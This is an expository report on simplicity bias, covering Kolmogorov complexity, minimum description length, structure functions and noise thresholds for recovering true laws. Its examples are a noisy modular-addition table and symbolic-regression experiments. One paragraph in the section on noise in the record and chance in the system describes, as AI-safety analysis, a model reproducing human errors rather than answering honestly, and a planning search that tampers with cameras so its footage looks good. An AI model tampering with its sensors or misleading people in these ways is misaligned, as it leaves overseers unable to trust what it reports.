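# Simplicity bias and whether minimal models recover the process that generated noisy data

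## The question: a hidden process, a noisy record and a fitted model

Simplicity bias is a learning method's built-in tendency to choose simple models over complicated ones that fit the data equally well. A model here can be an equation, a computer program or a neural network, which is a large formula with many adjustable numbers (its weights) that a training procedure tunes until the outputs match the data. The preference for simple models is old and is known as Occam's razor. It often rests on the hope that, because the data come from a definite process with measurement errors added, the simplest model of the data will be that process without the errors. Whether this is right depends a good deal on what "simplest" means and how much of the process one hopes to recover.

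A fish stock shows the parts of the problem. The true number of fish in the sea is a hidden state. Births and deaths turn this year's number into next year's, and that is the system's computation. Together they make up the generating process. A survey crew catches some of the fish and counts them, which gives a readout, the part of the system's behaviour that somebody records. The counts contain errors, or noise. An analyst who never sees the whole stock then fits a model to the counts. Auger-Méthé, Newman and colleagues (2020), in *A guide to state-space modeling of ecological time series*, write a toy version of the chain in two lines:

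$$z_t = \beta z_{t-1} + \epsilon_t$$

$$y_t = \alpha z_t + \eta_t$$

Here $z_t$ is the hidden state in year t and $y_t$ is the recorded count. β relates one year's stock to the next, α allows for counts that are always too low or too high, ε is chance variation in the population, and η is the survey error. Auger-Méthé and colleagues report that such models generally estimate the hidden state more accurately than the raw counts do. So a fitted model can be more accurate than its data, which counts in favour of the hope.

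They also warn that some quantities cannot be estimated however long one counts. In the toy model, doubling both the true number of fish and the size of its yearly swings while halving α leaves the counts exactly the same. The size of the stock is then not identifiable, meaning that more than one answer is compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions.

### Four kinds of recovery

"Recovering the process" can mean at least four things, and a taxi meter can illustrate the differences. The meter counts wheel turns and seconds at a standstill, and converts these into a fare. The driver writes each receipt by hand, rounding the fare up to the next whole pound. Someone with a log of trips and a box of receipts wants to model the meter.

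Predictive recovery means that the fitted model predicts new records as well as the noise allows. A model that forecasts next month's receipts to the penny achieves this, even though it outputs the rounded fare rather than the meter's exact fare. Function recovery means that the model gives the system's error-free output for every input. A printed list of the meter's exact fare for each possible trip would achieve this, but nothing in the list corresponds to the count of wheel turns halfway through a journey. State recovery means that the system's hidden variables can be read from the model's internal variables. A phone app that follows the car by satellite achieves this because it keeps a running distance and a running waiting time. Mechanism recovery means that the model's internal steps correspond to the system's and respond to interventions in the same way. The app does not achieve this,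 because if someone jacks up the car and spins the wheels, the meter climbs as if the car were moving while the app registers a parked car.

The last gap matters most to anyone who wants to change a system. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a barometer, whose readings predict the weather even though the air pressure it measures is not the mechanism that produces the weather. We can compare such forecasts with what happens and trust them to the extent that they match. A new intervention has no past outcomes to compare with, so only a plausible mechanism gives us grounds for believing the model.

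Research models show the same gap. In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) trained models on simulated current and voltage from the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the classic description of how a nerve cell fires. They withheld the three "gate" variables that control the flow of ions in those equations. Under an experimental set-up that fixes the voltage, they then decoded the fastest gate from the models' internal variables and the voltage with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. But the same decoding implied rates of change that agreed poorly with the true equations. This is partly because the equations divide an error in a gate's value by that gate's time constant, so a small error in a fast gate becomes a large error in its rate of change. The R² above 0.99 also makes the models look somewhat better than they are, because the voltage alone already gave 0.976.

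The four kinds also do not form a strict order. Zang and colleagues could sometimes decode the gates well from models with too few internal variables to predict well. Prediction can still sometimes be strong evidence about hidden states. *Ontic state recovery through prediction* (2026) analyses a set-up where an encoder compresses one set of readings and a predictor predicts a separate set from the result. If the readings to be predicted are rich enough, two underlying states that agree on them can differ only by a limited amount. A fare reading every second would constrain the meter's inner counts much more than one receipt per trip, which constrains them very little.

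### A table with wrong answers

The running example is a table of sums. Each entry is the remainder when a + b is divided by 113, written (a + b) mod 113, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 112. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, so the entry is 37. The full table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. A copyist replaces 10% of them, about 1,277, with wrong answers chosen at random, and a learner receives all or part of this copy.

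The clean version of the task comes from research on how small networks generalise. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) describes small transformers (the network design behind today's language models) that learned the whole table from 30–50% of its entries. *To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) added the wrong labels.

Function recovery here means that the model gets all 12,769 answers right. State recovery might mean finding the plain sum somewhere inside the model, such as 150 before it is reduced to 37. Mechanism recovery would mean that the model adds first and then takes the remainder. A model can get every answer right without recovering the state or the mechanism. Doshi and colleagues describe a network solution whose weights form cosine waves that repeat every 113 steps. It adds positions on a circle, so the wrap-around is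 automatic and 150 never appears.

### Noise in the record and chance in the system

The copyist's slips are observation noise because they happen after the computation and don't affect it. In other systems, the process itself includes randomness. Nautilus' *Why the Brain Is So Noisy* points out that the brain responds differently to the same stimulus from trial to trial, partly because a signal crosses the junction between two nerve cells with a probability of perhaps one half, or less. A model that filtered out this variation would be a worse model of the brain.

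With data over time, an analyst can often separate variation in the process from errors in the record. A bad breeding year leaves fewer fish for the next year, whereas a miscount doesn't change the number of fish, so only the bad year affects later counts. An analyst can't make this distinction from a single copy of the sum table, because a perfect adder with a careless copyist would produce the same kind of table as an adder that makes a mistake one time in ten with a careful copyist.

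Errors can also follow a pattern. Suppose the copyist writes an answer one too high whenever a is a multiple of ten. This makes 1,356 entries wrong, about as many as before, but a short rule now describes all the errors. The best predictor of the copyist's tables includes this rule, so predictive recovery and function recovery have different targets. With random slips they have the same target, because the most likely entry in any cell is still the correct one.

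Patterned error is the case that worries people in AI safety. The essay *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* considers a model that contains an account of how people reason, including their biases. It argues that the simplest way to get answers out of the model may be to reproduce people's mistakes, so a reasonable preference for simplicity would not be enough to produce honest answers. The essay has no experiment to support this argument, but the sum table with the multiples of ten has the same structure. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a more severe version. A model predicts what cameras will show, a search procedure looks for actions that lead to good footage, and some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The footage then looks good whatever the state of the world.

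### Learning the noise and copying the noise

A model of the corrupted table should capture the distribution of the noise but not the individual errors. The correct probabilistic model assigns 0.9 to the right answer in each cell and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the 112 wrong ones, a little under 0.001 each. It has to include the noise distribution because a model that assigned the right answer a probability of 1 would assign every error in the record a probability of 0.

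A model can instead copy the realised values, for example by storing the fact that the entry for 17 and 58 reads 4 when it should read 75. This is overfitting, which Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues describe in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* as a fit so close that the model captures noise instead of stable patterns. If a second copyist makes a fresh copy with independent slips, the bare rule matches 90% of the new entries, and no model can do better on average. A model that memorised the whole first copy matches about 81%, because its entry is the same as the new one only when both copyists got the cell right or, very rarely, made the same mistake.

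### Why the data never choose the model

If the learner sees 30% of the cells, or 3,831 of them, the other 8,938 could each hold any of 113 values, so the number of complete tables that agree with the sample has more than 18,000 digits. If the sample happens to contain no errors, one of these is the true table, but the data rule out none of the others.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues make the same count for a smaller problem in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. A yes-or-no function of seven binary inputs has 128 cases. After a learner has seen 64 of them, about 2 × 10¹⁹ functions still fit perfectly. A learner that picks among these at random does no better than chance on the other 64.

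The no free lunch theorem, as stated in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), says that if every possible labelling of the cases is equally likely beforehand, the training data give no evidence about the unseen cases, whatever the algorithm. A lookup table will always fit the training data, but it makes no predictions about other cases. Choosing among the models that fit therefore requires an inductive bias, which ranks them on grounds other than the data. The 2011 paper identifies the assumption that all labellings are equally likely as the problem. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) adds that virtually all data drawn under that assumption resist compression, whereas real datasets compress very well. This gives a bias towards simplicity some structure to exploit, but it doesn't show that simplicity is the right bias for a given system.

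### Simplest by which measure?

Counting parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, is the most familiar measure of a model's simplicity and probably the worst. Dubova and colleagues cite a formula with a single parameter that can trace anything from a straight line to the outline of an elephant. They also show the reverse case, in which polynomials of degree 3 and degree 1,000 both predict data from a cubic curve well. Part of the confusion is that "simple" can mean having few components or having little flexibility. Quantum electrodynamics has many theoretical components but is rigid in the sense that it makes extremely precise predictions.

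Another measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the object. The clean sum table is very simple by this measure, since one line of code prints it. The length depends on the programming language, though usually not by much for large objects. One can also count the elementary operations in the smallest circuit that computes the object, and this can give a very different ranking. A three-line program that loops a billion times is short, but a circuit that lays out every step may be enormous.

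For neural networks, a function's simplicity can also be measured by how often a network computes it when the weights are set at random, with more frequent functions counting as simpler. Mingard and colleagues found that for standard networks this probability falls roughly exponentially as a function becomes harder to compress, so the measure roughly tracks program length. But they could weaken the effect in certain networks by drawing the initial weights from a wider range, so simplicity in this sense depends partly on the network.

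### The optimistic argument

The hope from the beginning can now take the form of an argument:

Premise 1: The generating process is simple, meaning that it has a short description.

Premise 2: The noise is incompressible, meaning that no description of the errors is much shorter than a list of them.

Premise 3: The learner prefers simple models, by the same measure of simplicity.

Conclusion: The learner finds the generating process and leaves the noise out.

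For the sum table with random slips, all of this sounds plausible. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* also gives some general support to premise 1, with evidence that real data compress, and to premise 3, with evidence that modern networks favour low complexity. But the support for premise 1 is indirect, because a compressible record shows only that the process and the readout together have structure. The copyist with the multiples of ten leaves a compressible record too. The conclusion is also vaguer than it looks. The premises seem to support function recovery at most, and the network with the cosine waves achieves that without adding the way the table's maker did.

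The report first covers premise 2, in "How description length separates a rule from its exceptions", where the number of bits each wrong entry takes decides whether a list of exceptions is worth including. "When the shortest description is the true law" covers premise 1 and the conditions under which it is enough. "Why the smallest predictor can differ from the process it predicts" examines the step from the premises to the conclusion. "What neural networks treat as simple, and whether simple means true" covers premise 3, and the experiments in "What networks learn from wrong labels" test premises 2 and 3 together. "Tests on systems whose mechanism is known" checks the conclusion directly. "What interpretability methods can verify" discusses how researchers could tell whether a model has recovered the process when they don't already know the mechanism.

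## How description length separates a rule from its exceptions

Suppose the learner has 3,830 entries from the copyist's table of sums, about 30% of the whole, and 383 of them are wrong. The learner wants to send these answers to a friend who already has the questions. The minimum length of the message depends on whether the errors can be compressed, which premise 2 of the optimistic argument addressed.

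One way to send the data is to list every answer. An answer can take 113 values, so it needs log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits, and all 3,830 need about 26,100 bits. The other way is to send the rule, (a + b) mod 113, followed by a list of corrections. There are about 2¹⁷⁹⁰ ways to choose 383 entries out of 3,830, so identifying the wrong answers takes about 1,800 bits. Each could be any of 112 wrong values, so specifying those values takes another 2,600 bits. Together, the corrections take about 4,400 bits. If the rule takes 200 bits, a reasonable guess for a line or two of code, the whole message is about 4,600 bits. These numbers illustrate the running example and don't come from an experiment.

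Each wrong entry takes about 11.5 bits in this message, compared with 6.8 in the plain list, but the message is still shorter overall because the 3,447 correct entries take no bits of their own. Even if the copyist got nine entries in ten wrong at random, the rule with its corrections would take about 660 fewer bits than the plain list. So a rule can shorten the description even when most entries don't fit it, as long as the errors follow no pattern.

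### The shortest program

Could a cleverer message be much shorter than 4,600 bits? Kolmogorov complexity makes this question exact:

$$K(x) = \min\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here x is the record written as a string of 0s and 1s, U is a universal computer (one that can run any program), p is a program that makes U print x and stop, and ℓ(p) is the length of that program in bits. No string has a complexity much above its own length, because a program can always contain the string and print it. Grünwald and Vitányi (2010), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, contrast the digits of π with coin tosses. A fixed program can print the first n binary digits of π given n, so a million digits need only about 30 bits beyond the program itself, while a million coin tosses almost always need about a million bits.

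Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. At most about one string in a thousand has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string. The same counting applies to the list of corrections. If the copyist's slips are random, they almost certainly have no description much shorter than 4,400 bits. If they instead follow the multiples-of-ten pattern, one extra clause in the rule accounts for all of them and no list of corrections is needed.

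### Two meanings of "the simplest model that fits"

The message about the sums is a two-part code, in which the sender states a model and then the data given the model. In *Meaningful Information*, Vitányi (2006) uses observations of heavenly bodies as an example. The first part contains the laws of gravity and the settings of the observation, and the second contains the measurement errors.

The copyist's errors could belong to either part of the description. If the model must reproduce every recorded answer exactly, it has to contain the corrections, so it is about 4,600 bits long and the second part is empty. The probabilistic model instead assigns probability 0.9 to the right answer and a little under 0.001 to each wrong one. A standard code, the Shannon–Fano code, uses about log₂(1/p) bits for an outcome of probability p. Under this model, a correct entry takes 0.15 bits and a wrong one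 takes 10.1, which adds up to about 4,400 bits for the record. The model contains only the rule and the error rate.

Both messages have nearly the same total length. "The simplest model that fits" can therefore mean either the smallest model that reproduces every entry, including the errors, or the smallest model that allows the shortest total message, which leaves the errors out of the model. The optimistic argument depends on the second, probabilistic reading. A preference for short total messages isn't enough to select that reading without a further criterion for separating the model from the noise.

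### Kolmogorov's structure function

Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a way to decide this in the early 1970s. He treated a model as a finite set of possible records that includes the actual one. For the sums, one such set contains every list of 3,830 answers in which exactly 383 are wrong. The record x can be described in two parts. The first is the shortest program that lists the set S, which takes K(S) bits, and the second is the position of x in that list, which takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. Since this is one way of describing x, the total can't be less than K(x), apart from a small constant. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, note that using probability distributions instead of sets changes the lengths only by a term logarithmic in the length of the data.

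The structure function gives the size of the smallest set available for each budget of α bits:

$$h_x(\alpha) = \min\{\log_2 |S| : x \in S,\ K(S) \le \alpha\}$$

For the sums, four natural candidates show how the curve behaves. All figures are rough.

| Set used as the model | Bits for the model | Bits for the record given the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 3,830 answers | a few dozen | 26,100 | 26,100 |
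| Correct sums with 383 unknown errors | 200 | 4,400 | 4,600 |
| The same, with the errors in the first half of the record filled in | 2,400 | 2,200 | 4,600 |
| This record and no other | 4,600 | 0 | 4,600 |

A model limited to a few dozen bits is too crude, and the second part is huge. At about 200 bits, the model is long enough to contain the rule, and the second part shrinks by more than 21,000 bits. After that, each extra bit in the model shortens the second part by only one bit, because the extra bits encode the copyist's errors. Vereshchagin and Vitányi describe the stretch before the drop as underfitting and the one after it as overfitting.

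An algorithmic sufficient statistic is a model whose two-part total is as short as the shortest program for the data, apart from a small constant:

$$K(S) + \log_2 |S| = K(x) + O(1)$$

All the rows with a total of 4,600 meet this condition, including the set containing only this record. The minimal sufficient statistic is the one with the smallest K(S), which among these candidates is the rule with 383 unknown errors. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) describes it as dividing the data into relevant structure, given by the set, and remaining randomness, given by the position within the set. The missing criterion is therefore to minimise the total first and then, among the models that tie, to choose the one with the smallest K(S).

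### Random strings and structured strings

A thousand coin tosses have a complexity of about 1,000 bits. The best model is the set of all strings of length 1,000, which takes hardly any bits to specify. A model with a longer description would only include a copy of some of the tosses, so the minimal sufficient statistic contains almost no information. A string that alternates 0 and 1 a thousand times has a tiny complexity because a short program prints it, so its model is also small and there is almost no noise to describe.

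The two strings are at opposite ends of the scale of Kolmogorov complexity, yet neither has much structure. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (October 2026) criticises K as a measure of structure because it adds together the bits that come from organisation and those that come from irreducible randomness. A mixed case shows how the sufficient statistic separates them. In *Algorithmic statistics*, Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) append an equally long run of zeros to a random string. A good model is the set of all strings of that total length whose second half is zeros. The model captures the zeros, and the string's position within the set captures the random half.

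Sophistication measures the structured part. Vitányi treats the model as a function that turns the second part of the message into the data, and the sophistication of a string is the length of the shortest such function that still gives the shortest possible message. The function has to be total, meaning that it gives an output for every input. Without this requirement, the universal computer could serve as the model, with the whole program for the data in the second part, and every string would have a sophistication near zero. Random strings should have a sophistication near zero, and they do under this definition. At the other extreme, Vitányi shows that in some strings almost all the information counts as structure, so the simplest explanation of the string is the string itself. Kolmogorov questioned whether such strings occur in nature.

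### What the best-fit theorem establishes

A short description and a good fit are different things, and it takes a theorem to connect them. Vereshchagin and Vitányi measure the fit by the randomness deficiency:

$$\delta(x \mid S) = \log_2 |S| - K(x \mid S)$$

K(x | S) is the length of the shortest program that prints x given S as input. For a typical member of S, no description is much shorter than its position in the list of members, so the deficiency is near zero. An untypical member has features that allow a shorter description. The record of sums is extremely untypical of the set of all possible answers, with a deficiency of about 21,500 bits, because nearly all of its entries obey a rule that members of that set generally don't.

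Let β_x(α) be the lowest deficiency that any model of at most α bits can achieve. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that, up to terms logarithmic in the length of the data,

$$\beta_x(\alpha) = h_x(\alpha) + \alpha - K(x)$$

For any limit on the model's complexity, a model that minimises the two-part message also fits the data as well as any model within that limit. This is true even when the limit is too tight for a sufficient statistic, where a shorter message could have come at the expense of fit. The result holds with certainty for each individual record, whereas most statistical guarantees hold only with high probability. It also holds when the true model isn't among the candidates.

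The theorem is general, but it is only about how well a model fits the data, and a true model can fit badly. Vereshchagin and Vitányi imagine 100,000 tosses of a fair coin that all come up 0. A method that names the fair coin as the source is correct, but they call it a bad method because nothing in the data supports that answer. They say explicitly that they aim to model the data as well as possible instead of searching for the true cause.

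### Does the split isolate the meaningful part of the data?

The optimistic argument depends on a model that keeps the regularities and leaves out the noise. The minimal sufficient statistic appears to be such a model, but several objections suggest that this holds less generally than the sum table implies.

No program can compute K for every string. We can keep finding shorter descriptions, but in general we can't know whether a still shorter one exists. Vereshchagin and Vitányi partly address this problem by showing that a search can approach the shortest two-part message from above, and with it the best model, although nobody can approximate that model's fit to any useful precision.

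Computation time is not the only problem. Suppose the copyist's slips come from a pseudorandom generator, a short computer program that expands a 64-bit seed into digits that look random. The shortest description of the record then consists of the rule of addition, the generator and the seed, which might total a thousand bits. By the definitions above, everything in the errors except the 64 bits of the seed is regular. Premise 2 therefore fails, although no practical learner could detect this.

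Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, respond by limiting the observer's computing power. They look for the model that gives the shortest description under that limit, and count only the information in this model as structure, which they call epiplexity. If the generator is good and the observer doesn't have the seed, the slips count as noise again, which seems right for a learner. However, the split then depends on the observer as well as the data, because the same string can be random to one observer and structured to another.

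Program length also depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits this effect. For any two universal languages, the complexities of a string differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string. Grünwald and Vitányi give the example of running a Java program in LISP by adding a compiler, which has the same length whatever the program prints.

For small data this guarantee is weak. A compiler of 100,000 bytes is 800,000 bits long, about thirty times as long as the plain list of answers. One could even design a language in which a single symbol prints the copyist's record, errors included. In that language, the record might be simpler than the bare rule of addition. The usual reply is that the constant matters less as the data grow. If a hundred new copyists each make a copy with independent slips, the contrived symbol doesn't help encode the new errors, while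 the rule of addition saves bits on every copy. I find no comparable reply for a single short record, so in that case one has to choose a reasonable language.

A similar problem affects the small error terms in the theorems. In *Algorithmic Statistics*, Gács, Tromp and Vitányi warn that for very regular data, a logarithmic error can be larger than everything else in the equation. They therefore use a finer version of the complexity measure, because regular data are the ones whose meaning people want to assess.

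### Strings with no clear boundary

Vereshchagin (2010), in *Algorithmic Minimal Sufficient Statistics*, questions the definition of a sufficient model. A model counts as sufficient if its total description length is close to K(x), so someone has to choose a tolerance. The choice hardly matters for the sum table, because its curve has a sharp corner at the rule. Vereshchagin proves that other strings have no such corner. For these strings, the total rises so slowly as the model shrinks that a slightly larger tolerance admits a much smaller model. In one version of his construction, the minimal sufficient statistic of a string with a complexity of about a million bits shrinks by roughly 1,000 bits for each extra bit of tolerance, so allowing another 100 bits moves about 100,000 bits from "structure" to "noise".

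He also shows that a minimal sufficient statistic can fail to remove the noise cleanly even when its size is well defined. Suppose a specially constructed string y is followed by k random bits. The obvious model is the set of all strings made of y followed by any k bits, which keeps y and discards the rest. But adding every string of the same length with complexity below k makes the set barely bigger. The enlarged set takes about as many bits to describe and is also a minimal sufficient statistic, but it includes many strings unrelated to y, so it is hardly a cleaned-up version of the data.

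Vereshchagin fixes this by requiring that a short program that halts on every input can produce the model from the data. He proves that models meeting this stronger condition behave as a denoised string should. At the time, he left open whether every string that has a minimal sufficient statistic has one that meets this condition.

A simpler defence is that nobody is likely to meet a string that lacks a simple, well-fitting model. Vereshchagin and Shen point out that if you draw a string at random from a simple distribution, that distribution is almost always a good model for it. Strings without such a model exist mathematically, but Vereshchagin and Shen consider it a philosophical question whether they occur in the real world.

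### When every ordinary string has a tiny model

This defence is open to an objection from Epstein (2024), who argues in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* that the structure function is uninformative for the strings people actually encounter, because a tiny model is always sufficient for them.

Roughly, the construction runs every program of up to K(x) bits in parallel and lists the outputs in the order the programs finish. An ordinary string x appears before the very end of this list, so it belongs to a large block of outputs that takes few bits to specify, such as the first 2ᵐ outputs for a suitable m. Picking x out of the block takes most of the K(x) bits. Specifying the block and then x within it takes about as few bits as possible, so the block is a sufficient statistic with a very short description.

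For the sum table, such a block would be a set of strings whose only common property is having a program of up to 4,600 bits that finishes early enough. The model wouldn't contain the rule of addition, which would be in the second part of the message along with the errors. This rule is only 200 bits, so the constants might blur the comparison, but if a source had a long description, nearly all of that description would be counted as "noise". My table of four candidates avoided this problem only because it left such sets out.

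The exceptions are strings that carry a lot of information about the halting sequence, the infinite list of which programs eventually stop. Epstein relies on Leonid Levin's Independence Postulate, which implies that such strings can't be found in the physical world. One may doubt the postulate, but he also cites a theorem that supports much the same conclusion. If a program can simulate a random process, the probability that the process produces a string with m more bits of halting information than the program has is at most about 2⁻ᵐ. So anyone who assumes a computable generating process, as the optimistic argument seems to, can't easily escape the objection.

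Epstein concludes that separating a model from noise requires substantial restrictions on which models and encodings to consider. I think this is right, and Gács and colleagues had already said that their results were so general that further work should restrict the class of models. Practical work on minimum description length, which chooses models by the length of a two-part code, starts with a limited family of models and codes whose lengths one can compute. For the sums, an analyst might allow only functions of a and b with independent errors at a fixed rate. This would exclude Epstein's block and restore the split into 200 and 4,400 bits. A limit on computing time, as in the work of Finzi and colleagues, should also exclude the block, since finding it means running an astronomical number of programs.

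But the restriction is itself an assumption about the source. If the allowed family contains only functions with independent errors, the analyst has assumed in advance that the noise is independent. Epstein makes the related point that a scheme can't be falsified if it finds a perfect small model for every realistic string. A restricted family can be wrong, which is partly why its success is informative. The next section covers when such a choice leads to the true law.

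### Regular parts and real mechanisms

If the restrictions are sensible and the split works as intended, the first part of the message contains the regularities of the record, including any that the readout added, such as the copyist's habit at multiples of ten. The description length does not show that the rule of addition is the system's computation and the habit is an error in recording it. Gács and colleagues give the example of a painting, where the relevant information could be the image, the brush strokes or some finer detail, depending on what one is interested in. Their mathematical criterion picks out a division regardless of that interest.

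The regular part of a description also needn't work the way the source does. In Kolmogorov's scheme a model is a set S, and K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists the set, even if a different program produced the data. The table's maker might have found each answer by starting at a and counting up b steps, going back to 0 after 112. Another maker might add the two numbers, divide by 113 and keep the remainder, and a third might turn a dial with 113 marks. If the same careless copyist then copied out the answers, all three methods would give the same set of possible records, and so the same structure function for any record they produced.

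## When the shortest description is the true law

Once an analyst has fixed a family of models and a way of encoding them, they can compute whether the true law gives the shortest description. The answer depends on the amount of data. In the copyist's table, the rule of addition takes about 200 bits to state. With 10% random slips, it saves about 5.7 bits per entry compared with the plain list, so it gives a shorter description only when the record has more than about 35 entries. If nine entries in ten are wrong, the saving falls to about 0.22 bits per entry, and the rule needs about 890 entries. With fewer entries, the shortest description omits the rule, even though the generating process is just as simple.

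So premise 1 of the optimistic argument, that the process has a short description, isn't enough by itself. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, worked out how noisy a given amount of data can be before the law can't be recovered from it. Their laws are closed-form equations, which combine a fairly small number of basic functions such as addition, multiplication and cosine. Each reading is the law's output plus a normally distributed random error with mean zero.

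### The law against a constant

Their description length is the length of a two-part code, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits):

$$H(m) = -\ln \int p(D \mid m,\theta)\,p(\theta \mid m)\,d\theta \;-\; \ln p(m)$$

Here m is the form of an equation, θ is the set of constants in it, and D is the data. The term p(D | m, θ) is the probability of the data if the equation and its constants are right. The priors p(θ | m) and p(m) express how plausible the constants and the equation are before seeing the data. The integral averages over the constants because the aim is to find the form of the equation. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an equation given the data is proportional to $e^{-H(m)}$, so the equation with the shortest description is the most probable.

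Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues chose the prior p(m) so that each operation appears about as often, and with about as much variation, as in an existing collection of equations. Under this prior, equations with no operations, such as y = constant, are the most plausible before any data are considered. The researchers call these equations trivial.

With normally distributed errors, a standard approximation called the Bayesian information criterion gives

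$$H(m) \approx \frac{N}{2}\left[\ln(2\pi s_y^2) + 1\right] + \frac{k+1}{2}\ln N - \ln p(m)$$

where N is the number of data points, $s_y^2$ is the mean squared gap between the readings and the fitted equation, and k is the number of constants. The extra 1 in k + 1 is for the noise level, which the analyst also has to estimate.

Now compare the true law m* with a constant mᶜ. The law's gaps are pure noise, so their mean square is about $s_\epsilon^2$, the noise variance. The constant misses all the variation in the law as well, so its mean square is about $s_\epsilon^2 + \langle\delta^2\rangle$, where $\langle\delta^2\rangle$ is the variance of the law's error-free output over the observed inputs. The constant has k = 1 and the law has k = k*. Subtracting one description length from the other leaves

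$$H(m^c) - H(m^*) \approx \frac{N}{2}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\langle\delta^2\rangle}{s_\epsilon^2}\right) - \frac{k^*-1}{2}\ln N - \Delta$$

The first term is how much the law shortens the description by fitting the data better. Of the other two terms, one is the length added by the law's additional constants, and the other is the prior gap Δ = ln p(mᶜ) − ln p(m*), the number of extra nats needed to state the law. The law has the shorter description as long as the reduction from better fit exceeds these two additions combined.

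### The threshold

Setting the difference to zero and solving for the noise gives the threshold:

$$s_\epsilon^{\times} = \left[\frac{\langle\delta^2\rangle}{\left(\dfrac{p(m^c)}{p(m^*)}\right)^{2/N} N^{(k^*-1)/N} - 1}\right]^{1/2}$$

The ratio p(mᶜ)/p(m*) is $e^{\Delta}$, so the right-hand side contains no new quantities. To see how the formula behaves, we can use a law with a variance of 1, two constants and a log-prior gap of 20 nats. These values are illustrative and don't come from the experiment.

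| Data points | Noise (standard deviation) | Saving from better fit, nats | Extra cost of the law, nats | Shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 34.7 | 22.3 | Law |
| 100 | 2 | 11.2 | 22.3 | Constant |
| 400 | 2 | 44.6 | 23.0 | Law |
| 400 | 4 | 12.1 | 23.0 | Constant |

The threshold is about 1.33 for 100 points and about 2.86 for 400. In both cases, the law can give the shortest description even when the noise is larger than the variation the law explains. Four times as much data roughly doubles the tolerable noise, because the threshold grows approximately with the square root of N when N is large.

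The formula is only an upper bound, because it compares the law with just one alternative, the constant. Above the threshold, the constant has the shorter description on average, so the law can't have the shortest. Below it, an equation of intermediate complexity may have a shorter description than either.

More readings don't help much if they cover the wrong inputs, since $\langle\delta^2\rangle$ is the variance over the observed range. *Enhancing generalizability of model discovery across parameter space with multi-experiment equation learning* gives an example from population growth. When a simulated population starts at a density of 0.25 instead of 0.05, the data cover much less of the growth curve. A population that starts at its equilibrium of 0.5 doesn't change at all, so its data contain no information about the growth law except the equilibrium value. In the formula, the variance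 and the threshold are then both zero.

The threshold also depends on the prior. *Uncovering the limits of model discovery*, the researchers' plain-language account of the work, says that beyond the transition no "machine scientist" will ever uncover the true model. This seems too strong without the qualifier "from these data and with this prior". The paper itself is more careful, and says the true model is impossible to identify for someone who lacks additional information about it. If a physicist has independent reasons to expect a certain kind of equation, and these reduce the log-prior gap in the example from 20 nats to 5, the threshold for 100 points rises from 1.33 to about 2.5.

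### One equation at 21 noise levels

To test the analysis, Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues generated data from a known equation:

$$y = c_1 x_1 (c_2 + x_2)\cos(x_1)$$

They drew x₁ and x₂ at random between −2 and 2, and made 40 datasets of 100 points at each of 21 noise levels, from 0.16 to 6.2. For each dataset, a program called the Bayesian machine scientist searched for equations with short descriptions. It stores an equation as a tree of operations and proposes changes to parts of the tree. It favours changes that shorten the description but sometimes accepts one that lengthens it. The researchers counted the law as learnable from a dataset if the search found no equation with a shorter description than the true one.

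At low noise, the true law always had the shortest description. Starting at a noise level of about 0.6, another equation sometimes had a shorter one, and above 2 this happened in virtually every dataset. Above about 3, most of the equations that the search visited were trivial or nearly so.

Trivial equations hardly appeared below a noise level of 2, but from 0.6 upward the law no longer had the shortest description in some datasets. Between those levels, intermediate equations must have had shorter descriptions than the law. On average, the shortest description near the transition was indeed shorter than both the law's and the constant's, especially in small datasets. The threshold formula still came close to the observed transition for two different equations and for datasets of 25 to 400 points. When the researchers divided each noise level by its predicted threshold, the curves for all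 ten combinations of equation and dataset size roughly coincided.

One shorter equation is enough to prove that the law isn't the shortest description, but a search that finds none may have missed one. We can therefore be more certain when the law fails this test than when it passes, though at low noise the theory also predicts that it will pass.

### Good predictions on both sides of the transition

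The researchers also used the shortest equation from each search to predict new readings. Since the new readings contain noise too, no model can have a typical error below the noise level. The prediction errors were close to this limit at low and high noise, and were clearly larger only around the transition.

The shortest model predicts well at low noise because the search has found the law, and at high noise because the law hardly matters for prediction. In the example where the law's output has a variance of 1, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The typical error is 5 for the true law and √26, or about 5.1, for a constant. The constant is only 2% worse, although it captures none of the law's dependence on the inputs. At the 100-point threshold, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1.33, the constant's error is 25% higher than the true law's. That difference is noticeable,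 but 100 points are too few for it to justify the longer equation.

A model can therefore predict almost as well as the true function without recovering any of it. Using the constant to predict the next noisy reading loses almost no accuracy. But averaging 100 readings at the same input reduces the noise from 5 to 0.5, which makes the constant's error obvious.

Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues gave the same data to small neural networks with four hidden layers of ten units each. They stopped training when the error on a separate validation set began to rise, and kept the best of three runs. At high noise, the networks predicted as well as the equations did. As the noise fell, the networks' error eventually stopped falling because it was limited by how well they could interpolate between data points, a source of error that the correct equation doesn't have.

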